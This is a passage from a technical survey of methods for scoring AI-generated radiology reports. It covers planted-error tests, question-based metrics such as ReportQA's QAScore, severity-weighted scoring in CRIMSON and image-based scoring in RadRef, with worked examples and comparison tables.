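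The models in the experiment may have failed at matching findings, at judging significance or at the arithmetic, so the result doesn't show that severity is irrelevant. For ICARE, clinicians could label a sample of questions as urgent, important or incidental, and a program could apply the weights. Each question should have its own label, because the lung-lobe cluster could contain questions about both a collapsed lobe and an old scar.

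Weighting doesn't help if the test set has almost no urgent cases. Estimating a miss rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 patients with the finding. If three patients in 1,000 have free air, finding 96 of them would take about 32,000 ordinary scans. At that rate, the 590 scans from IU X-ray would include about two cases. A hospital that wants to measure how often free air is missed would have to collect positive scans on purpose.

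### Planting errors to see whether the clusters find them

Resampling can show that a gap is larger than chance would explain, but not that omissions caused it. To test the cause, researchers need reports with known errors, which they usually create by inserting the errors themselves.

*ReXErr* describes an early pipeline for adding errors to radiology reports. Its developers worked with three radiologists to choose 12 types of error, from invented findings to typing mistakes. GPT-4o then inserted errors of three sampled types into each MIMIC-CXR report. Some types depended on the report's content, so the pipeline changed a tube's position only if the report mentioned a tube. A clinician reviewed 100 altered reports and judged 83 plausible. The 12 types include changing a finding from present to absent but not deleting it, so the pipeline can test false denials but not silent omissions.

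Bologna and colleagues focused on hallucinations and omissions. They had GPT-4.1 insert 2,064 false findings into reports on several kinds of scan and many body parts, and remove 2,130 real ones, with one to three errors of a single type in each report. GPT-4.1 then checked whether each change was plausible for that scan and tried again if it was not. An expert who read 100 of the results found six implausible.

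The researchers then asked language models to count the errors. Depending on the instructions, GPT-4.1 mini's counts correlated with the true numbers at a tau of 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and 0.74 to 0.75 for missing findings. The models found most of the false findings but undercounted the missing ones when a report had more than one.

The instructions may be partly to blame. They list missing findings as an error but also tell the model to evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports, which excludes any finding that one report never mentions. The planted omissions were also of two kinds. In nine of the 12 examples given to GPT-4.1, a normal statement replaces the finding, such as an intact ligament in place of a torn one. The other three delete the finding. The results therefore don't show whether the models had more trouble with replaced findings or deleted ones.

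Nobody appears to have run such a test on ICARE's clusters, but it would be straightforward. A researcher would copy the reference reports, delete every mention of granulomas from a random half of those that have one, and run ICARE as if a model had written the copies. Because of ICARE's filter, the agent should rarely guess the deleted details correctly. If its answers matched for all the intact reports and up to a quarter of the altered ones, ICARE-GT for granulomas would fall to between 50% and 63%. ICARE-GEN and the scores for other clusters should hardly change.

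A smaller fall could mean that the granuloma cluster contains unrelated questions. If 40% of its questions were about something else, ICARE-GT would fall only to between 70% and 78%. If the lung-lobe cluster fell as well, the two clusters would partly measure the same thing, as their sample questions suggest. Repeating the test with false denials and invented granulomas would show whether position on the plot separates omission from hallucination. The developer could also vary the share of altered reports to find the smallest problem the plot can reveal.

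The test also needs a control with no errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses two samples from the same model as its control, so any difference between them must be a false alarm. For ICARE, the control could be reworded copies of the reference reports. Agreement should be close to 100% in every cluster, and a result well below that in any cluster would be due to style.

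Scoring methods are often overly sensitive to writing style. Banerjee and colleagues took 240 chest X-ray reports from hospitals in six countries, had GPT-4 rewrite them in the style of MIMIC-CXR, and then planted errors in the rewritten versions. They scored each faulty report against both the original and the rewritten version without the planted errors. Six of the seven methods gave significantly better scores when the styles matched, at every hospital. The exception was the only method with a large language model as the judge, which is mildly encouraging for ICARE. A control for style is still worthwhile, because both baselines learned to write from other hospitals' reports and ICARE tested them on reports from Indiana.

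Planted errors are easier to find than real ones because the rest of the altered report matches the reference word for word. A real draft differs from the reference in dozens of harmless ways that can hide an omission. A method that misses planted granuloma omissions therefore can't be trusted to find real ones, but a method that finds them may still fail on a model's own reports.

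## Fixed lists of findings and checks against the image

ICARE's clusters need so much checking because an algorithm drew their boundaries. Radiologists can instead list the findings in advance, so that every question or error belongs to a known finding. A rare emergency then has its own row in the results. *SPEC-CXR*, by Lee, Cho and colleagues, lists 89 findings and 33 diagnoses for chest X-rays, including air under the diaphragm, the usual sign of free air in the abdomen. If a test set contains no such case, the row is empty, and the developer knows that the test couldn't measure performance on that finding. But a fixed list can't reveal a problem with a subject that nobody put on it.

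### Trees of findings and attributes

*ReportQA*, whose image-free experiment exposed the negative prior bias, is mainly a method for grading reports, and its lists are unusually detailed. It covers chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and three collections of CT scans, one of the brain, one of the chest and one mainly of the abdomen. Radiologists made two trees for each collection. One arranges findings and diagnoses from general to specific, with diffuse brain atrophy (shrinkage) below brain atrophy. The other lists 15 attributes a report might give for a finding: presence, location, distribution, number, dimension, density, shape, margin, enhancement (how much it brightens after an injection of contrast dye), internal features, secondary effects, severity, chronicity (how long it has been there), clinical score and certainty.

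The questions come from the reference reports in four steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, extracts the findings and their attributes from each report. The researchers use this first pass to find nodes that the trees lack.
2. The model matches everything to the corrected trees and discards whatever fits no node.
3. A program fills in templates to turn each pairing of a finding and an attribute into a multiple-choice question.
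4. Another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, answers every question without a report and again with the reference report. The researchers remove questions that it gets right without a report and questions that it tends to get wrong with one.

This left about 660,000 questions on 6,857 reports, with the number per report ranging from 64 for abdominal CT to 109 for chest X-rays. Because of the first step, the trees are partly learned from the reports too, so they are less likely to lack a common subject.

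Some of *ReportQA*'s questions are about the exact finding in the reference report, and others are about its more general parent finding. If the reference report describes diffuse brain atrophy and the generated report mentions only brain atrophy, the generated report fails the specific question but passes the general one. Negative questions ask about findings that are not in the reference report, so they detect false findings. Unlike ICARE, which also bases questions on the generated report, *ReportQA* can detect a false finding only if one of its negative questions covers it.

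The judge can answer "Insufficient information", so a developer who kept the answers could count silent omissions and false denials separately, although the score marks both wrong. This option should also keep the filter from removing routine negatives, because a judge with no report no longer has to guess "no".

### The QAScore

The QAScore combines one score for the findings in the reference report with another for the findings absent from it:

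Score_pos = share of questions about present findings that the judge answers correctly from the generated report

Score_neg = exp(−λ × FPR)

QAScore = 2 × Score_pos × Score_neg / (Score_pos + Score_neg)

FPR is the share of negative questions for which the generated report wrongly lists the finding as present, and λ sets how heavily these errors count. Suppose a report gets 45 of 60 positive questions right and wrongly lists the finding as present for four of 40 negative questions. Score_pos is 0.75 and FPR is 0.1. If λ is 5, Score_neg is 0.61 and the QAScore is 0.67. If λ is 1, Score_neg is 0.90 and the QAScore is 0.82. The choice of λ therefore affects how a model that misses findings ranks against one that invents them.

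QAScore is the harmonic mean of Score_pos and Score_neg, so it falls to zero if either does. A template that calls every patient normal would have a Score_neg of 1 but a Score_pos close to zero, so its QAScore would also be close to zero. This avoids the problem seen on IU X-ray, where such a template made hardly more errors than the best model.

If the judge gets the presence question wrong, every other question about that finding also counts as wrong. Missing a mass that the radiologist described in eight ways therefore adds eight or more wrong answers, while missing a pneumothorax recorded in two words might add one or two. The number of details is a poor guide to urgency, for the same reason cluster size was.

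To compare the QAScore with radiologists' judgments, the researchers used the 100 report pairs in RadEvalX, where two radiologists had counted the errors. The QAScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 with the total number of errors. The next best was GREEN, an error-counting method by Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), at 0.42, while BLEU-4 reached 0.12. With 100 pairs, the true correlation for the QAScore could be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.59, so its lead over GREEN could be chance. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *GEMA-Score*, report a Kendall's tau of 0.45 on RadEvalX for their own method. The QAScore reached 0.39 by the same measure, and the comparison in *ReportQA* did not include GEMA-Score. Corbière and colleagues also used a larger test set, with 624 candidate reports by three report-writing models.

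In a basic test, the judge, Qwen3.5-27B, answered almost every question correctly from the reference reports. This result was partly guaranteed, because the filter had removed the questions the judge got wrong. Smaller judges with four or nine billion parameters scored above 0.95, but one with 0.8 billion scored about 0.7.

### How 2026 models scored

The table gives average QAScores for models that wrote whole reports. A dash means that the researchers published no score.

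| Model | Chest X-ray | Brain CT | Chest CT | Abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Hulu-Med-32B | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| MedGemma 1.5 (4B) | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
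| Lingshu-32B | 0.25 | – | – | – |
| RadFM | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| CT-CHAT | – | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest score on three of the four collections, ahead of every model built for medicine. Chest X-rays were easier than CT for most models, probably because far more X-rays are available for training. CT-CHAT, which was trained on chest CT, scored zero on brain scans.

The CT scores understate what the commercial models could do, because each received only three slices of a scan that can have hundreds, and many small findings would fall between those slices. But GPT-5.4's score rose only modestly when the number of slices increased from one to nine. More detailed instructions also helped GPT-5.4 and Hulu-Med. These models date from mid-2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

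Models did best on presence. They did moderately well on location, size and certainty, though results varied a lot between models and collections. Typical accuracy was close to zero on margin, chronicity and enhancement. ICARE's clusters could not easily show these differences because they mostly group questions by finding, so a question about a nodule's margin would be grouped with one about whether there is a nodule.

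A model that can see a nodule's margin may still score near zero on questions about it. These questions are asked only when the radiologist described the margin, and a generated report that mentions the nodule but not its margin gets no credit, the same as a report that misses the nodule. Either way, the referrer doesn't learn about the margin, and a spiky margin is one of the signs that a nodule may be cancer. A developer would need to ask the model directly about the margin to find out whether it failed to see it or left it out of the report.

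### Shorter lists for chest X-rays

*CLEAR* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from just 13 conditions from CheXpert, a widely used labelling scheme. A language model labels each condition in each report as positive, negative or unclear. If both reports mark a condition as positive, the method compares five attributes: whether it is new, how it has changed, how severe it is, where it is and what follow-up the report recommends. The list has no entry for spinal wear, and a calcified granuloma would at best count as a "lung lesion", so CLEAR would probably have missed the most distinctive gaps in ICARE's results.

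The accuracy of fine attributes also depends on the language model that extracts them. Jiang and colleagues had five radiologists rate each attribute extracted from 100 MIMIC-CXR reports, from 0 (incorrect) to 1 (correct). GPT-4o averaged between 0.78 and 0.94, depending on the attribute. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, averaged 0.40 for follow-up recommendations.

Lee and colleagues at the Korean company Lunit (MICCAI 2025) measured how much fixed lists leave out. They had a language model check whether a list accounted for everything in each of 2,347 MIMIC-CXR reports. CheXpert's list fully covered 56.8% of the reports, a general medical vocabulary with 210 terms covered 73.7%, and their own list of 122 entries, drawn up by three radiologists, covered 81.9%.

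They then calculated an F1 score for each finding in reports by three models, CXRReportGen, MAIRA-2 and Med-Gemini, and sorted the findings into 15 groups. In nine groups, even the best model's F1 for detecting a finding was below 0.2. The F1 scores are probably low partly because the findings are rare, which lowers precision. Med-Gemini was the best overall but did noticeably worse than the other two on bones and joints. In a manual check of 50 report pairs, the language model was right 91.8% of the time about whether a finding was present, but only 75.3% of the time about comparisons with earlier exams.

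### Counting errors without a list

Other methods use a language model to find the errors in each pair of reports, so they aren't limited to a fixed list. Bannur and colleagues' RadFact checks whether one report supports each sentence in the other. On MIMIC-CXR, the reference reports supported only 52.9% of MAIRA-2's sentences. Bannur and colleagues point out that RadFact ignores clinical significance and that a single wrong detail can fail a whole sentence. For example, a sentence that correctly reports a pneumothorax but misses that it has improved counts as unsupported. RadFact also can't detect contradictions between sentences in the same report, because it judges them one at a time.

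GREEN is a language model with about seven billion parameters. Ostmeier and colleagues trained it on 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports for which GPT-4 had counted the errors in each of the six ReXVal categories. Its score is the number of matched findings divided by the total of matched findings and significant errors, so a report with six matches and two significant errors scores 75%.

GREEN also writes a sentence explaining each error, and Ostmeier and colleagues cluster these sentences within each category. Each model's summary then quotes the most typical sentences from the largest cluster. In their example, the typical false finding was a small right pleural effusion. This is a useful compromise between fixed error types and learned groups of findings, but the summary would leave out a rare finding that a model always misses, because it would never form the largest cluster.

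Disagreement between radiologists limits how well any such method can do. In ReXVal, two radiologists' counts of significant errors in the same report differed by 0.83 on average, and GREEN's counts differed from theirs by 1.02.

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, address severity, which most of these methods treat crudely or not at all. A language model, GPT-5.2, extracts the abnormal findings from both reports and gives each a weight:

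- 1.0 if it is urgent, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart.
- 0.5 if it changes treatment but is not urgent, such as a moderate effusion.
- 0.25 if it is worth recording but needs no action.
- 0 if it is harmless or expected at the patient's age.

The weights depend on the patient. Calcium in the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may have a weight of 0.5 in a 25-year-old. The score is (C − F)/W, where C is the credit for findings that appear in both the generated and reference reports, F is the weight of the false findings, and W is the total weight of the findings in the reference report. A normal template scores 0, and a separate formula keeps negative scores above −1.

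Suppose the reference report lists an urgent pneumothorax and a nodule, so W is 1.5. A generated report that mentions only the pneumothorax scores 1/1.5, or 0.67, and one that mentions only the nodule scores 0.33. If a report mentions both but puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side, the pneumothorax gets 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, of its credit, and the report scores 0.78. Baharoon and colleagues argue that partial credit is justified because the report still directs the radiologist to the right problem. That is reasonable if a radiologist checks the draft carefully, but a doctor who acted on an unchecked draft might put a chest tube into the healthy side.

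On ReXVal, weighting the errors raised agreement with radiologists' counts of significant errors from a tau of 0.72–0.74 to 0.77–0.80, though with only 50 cases the uncertainty ranges overlap. CRIMSON also passed all 30 test cases in a set where GREEN passed ten. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team that built CRIMSON also designed the cases, which test features it was built to have, such as attention to the patient's age. The rubric applies only to chest X-rays, and because CRIMSON ignores statements that something is normal, it treats wrongly denying a finding the same as leaving it out.

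### When the radiologist missed it too

All of these methods compare one text with another. If neither report mentions a nodule that is on the scan, comparing them won't reveal it.

| On the scan | Reference report | Generated report | Result of comparing the texts | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | No mention | No mention | Agreement | Both missed it |
| Nodule | No mention | Nodule | False finding | The model was right |
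| No nodule | Nodule | Nodule | Agreement | Both were wrong |
| No nodule | Nodule | No mention | Omission | The model was right |

A model that listed a nodule for exactly the same Seoul patients as the radiologists did would have had 100% recall against their reports but only 21% against CT, though an X-ray can't show every nodule that CT does. Omissions shared by models and radiologists are unlikely to be rare, because models learn what to mention from radiologists' reports.

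Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit for CLEAR, and it also applies to *RadSEM* (2026), a newer method that compares two Findings sections. Few patients have a same-day CT scan to check against instead. Some programs check the statements in a report against the image, which can reveal a false finding but not a silent omission, since that leaves no statement to check.

### Scoring a report against the image

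*RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) uses the image to estimate which findings from a list of 69 should be in the report. The method needs the chest X-ray, the generated report and the reason for the exam, but no reference report, so a hospital could run it before a radiologist has read the scan.

1. **Estimate a belief for each finding.** A vision–language model, MedGemma-27B, answers two opposite questions, such as "Is pleural effusion present in the chest X-ray?" and whether the chest is free of it. The belief is the average of the probability of "yes" to the first and the probability of "no" to the second. A model that tends to answer "yes" to everything ends up near 50%.
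2. **Raise beliefs that are too low.** A different model, RadVLM, describes the X-ray five times without being asked about any particular finding. If four of the five descriptions mention an effusion and the belief was 0.60, it rises to 0.80.
3. **Sort the report's claims.** GPT-4o mini labels each finding as asserted, denied or unmentioned. "Possible effusion" counts as asserted, and "lungs are clear" counts as a denial of every finding it rules out.
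4. **Score each claim.** An asserted finding scores its belief minus 0.75, a denied finding scores 0.25 minus its belief, and an unmentioned finding scores zero.
5. **Combine the scores.** Findings count more if they are relevant to the reason for the exam and if the belief is far from 50%. The total is divided by the highest total that a report on that X-ray could have reached.

The rule in step 4 comes from the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts by squared error. An assertion counts as a forecast of 1, a denial as 0, and silence as one half. Subtracting the score for silence from the other two gives the formulas above.

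In one published example, a patient had fever and worsening breathlessness, and the belief for a pleural effusion was 0.80. MAIRA-2's report omitted the possible effusion that the radiologist's report mentioned.

| What the report does | Calculation | Score before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts the effusion | 0.80 − 0.75 | +0.05 |
| Does not mention it | | 0 |
| Denies it | 0.25 − 0.80 | −0.55 |

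The rule separates a silent omission from a false denial, which ICARE-GT can't do, but it penalizes silence very little. After weighting, mentioning the effusion added only 0.01 to the radiologist's score, while correctly denying a pneumothorax added 0.08 to each report's score. The radiologist's report scored 0.20 overall and MAIRA-2's scored 0.04. If the belief had been 0.60, correctly mentioning the effusion would have lowered the score, because silence scores best whenever the belief is between 0.25 and 0.75.

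### Agreement with radiologists

Schwartz and colleagues first tested RadRef on ReXVal, which has four candidate reports for each of 50 X-rays. For each pair of reports on the same X-ray, they checked whether a method gave the better score to the report in which radiologists had counted fewer errors. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | False findings | Omissions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
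| CRIMSON | 77.7% | 68.7% | 76.9% |
| RadFact | 76.9% | 55.8% | 72.6% |
| GREEN | 71.4% | 68.5% | 73.9% |
| RadRef | 69.8% | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| BLEU-4 | 42.2% | 49.1% | 45.1% |

RadFact is good at ranking reports by false findings but hardly better than guessing at ranking them by omissions. RadRef was slightly ahead on omissions, although its lead over GREEN and CRIMSON could be chance. These percentages exclude pairs that a method scored equally. RadRef gave different scores to only 62% of pairs, and if ties count as half right, its overall agreement falls to 64.3%.

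ReXVal cannot be used to test RadRef's main advantage. Its radiologists counted errors by comparing each candidate with the reference report, so a finding missing from both never counted as an omission. For a fairer test, Schwartz and colleagues had two radiologists mark reports on another 100 X-rays while looking at the images. Each X-ray came with the original radiologist's report and one generated by a model, MAIRA-2 for 50 X-rays and LLaVA-Rad for the other 50. The two radiologists did not know which report was which.

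When RadRef and the readers ranked the two reports on each X-ray by omissions, RadRef's agreement with the readers was a tau of 0.30, compared with 0.39 between the readers themselves. This is encouraging, since methods that use the radiologist's report as the standard can't make this comparison, but the uncertainty range for RadRef's tau is 0.10 to 0.47.

The results were weaker when the researchers compared the 100 generated reports with one another. The table gives the share of pairs that each method ranked in the same order as each reader. The last row uses one reader's rankings to predict the other's.

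| Method | Omissions, reader 1 | Omissions, reader 2 | False findings, reader 1 | False findings, reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadRef | 64.1% | 53.0% | 50.1% | 51.9% |
| CRIMSON | 63.1% | 49.2% | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| GREEN | 61.0% | 53.4% | 51.6% | 58.7% |
| RadFact | 60.6% | 57.0% | 57.6% | 58.0% |
| BLEU-4 | 63.4% | 53.5% | 47.4% | 62.7% |
| The other reader | 65.6% | 62.7% | 71.0% | 57.5% |

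RadRef did no better on omissions than BLEU-4, which only counts shared words, and no method clearly beat guessing for the second reader. CRIMSON was far ahead on false findings. RadRef-FF, a separate version of RadRef that counts only confidently contradicted assertions, agreed with the readers on 53.4% and 61.7% of pairs.

The readers' instructions may explain some of the poor agreement. The readers counted a wrong side or severity as an omission, but RadRef doesn't check either. They also counted calling an abnormal structure normal as a false finding, whereas RadRef-FF considers only findings that the report asserts. A larger study that marked silent omissions and false denials separately would be a better test. It could also count the findings that both reports missed and how many of them RadRef detects, since detecting such findings is the strongest reason to use RadRef.

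### The beliefs come from another model

RadRef replaces the radiologist's report with the judgment of a vision–language model, which also makes errors. When Schwartz and colleagues changed the model that answers the questions, its agreement with radiologists on ReXVal changed a lot.

| Model that supplies the beliefs | Agreement on both error types |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 73.1% |
| Lingshu-32B | 68.6% |
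| RadVLM-7B | 60.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 43.3% |

With the small version of MedGemma, the ranking was worse than guessing. That model tended to assign high belief to false findings, averaging 0.75 for findings that a candidate report asserted and the reference report denied, compared with 0.30 for the larger version. The larger version also tends to include findings that aren't there when it writes reports, and high belief in an absent finding would make an accurate report look wrong.

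With MedGemma-27B, 23.4% of radiologists' reports on 500 X-rays scored below zero, meaning worse than an empty report. Some of those reports may contain real errors, but nobody checked the cases individually. The share below zero differed by 15 percentage points between MedGemma and Lingshu, so many of the low scores probably reflect the model's mistakes. The accuracy of the model's beliefs was also measured against findings in radiologists' reports, so a finding the radiologist missed could count as a model error.

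The wording of the list matters too. When the researchers replaced the 69 findings with 62 terms from a standard medical vocabulary, agreement on omissions fell from 70.2% to 55.7%. The image also affects agreement, which fell clearly when they scored reports against other patients' X-rays. But the model that supplies the beliefs should not be the one that wrote the report.

### What each method can expose

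The methods have different weaknesses, so a developer could use one to catch what another misses, for example by running RadRef on reports that ICARE scores highly. "Severity" in the last column means how clinically serious an error is, not whether a report calls a finding mild or severe.

| Method | Concepts that nobody listed | Fine attributes | Errors shared with the reference report | Severity of errors |
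|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICARE with clusters | Yes, if enough questions mention them | Partly, but mixed together in clusters | No | No |
| *ReportQA* | Only after someone adds them to the trees | Yes, 15 attributes | No | No |
| CLEAR | No, 13 conditions | Yes, five attributes | No | No |
| SPEC-CXR | No, 122 entries | Location, severity and change | No | No |
| RadFact | Yes | A wrong detail fails the sentence, without a label | No | No |
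| GREEN | Yes, but the summary favours common ones | Location, severity and change | No | Significant or insignificant only |
| CRIMSON | Yes, on chest X-rays | Yes, eight kinds of error | No | Yes, four levels |
| RadRef | No, 69 findings | No | Yes, if the belief model sees the finding | Only relevance to the reason for the exam |
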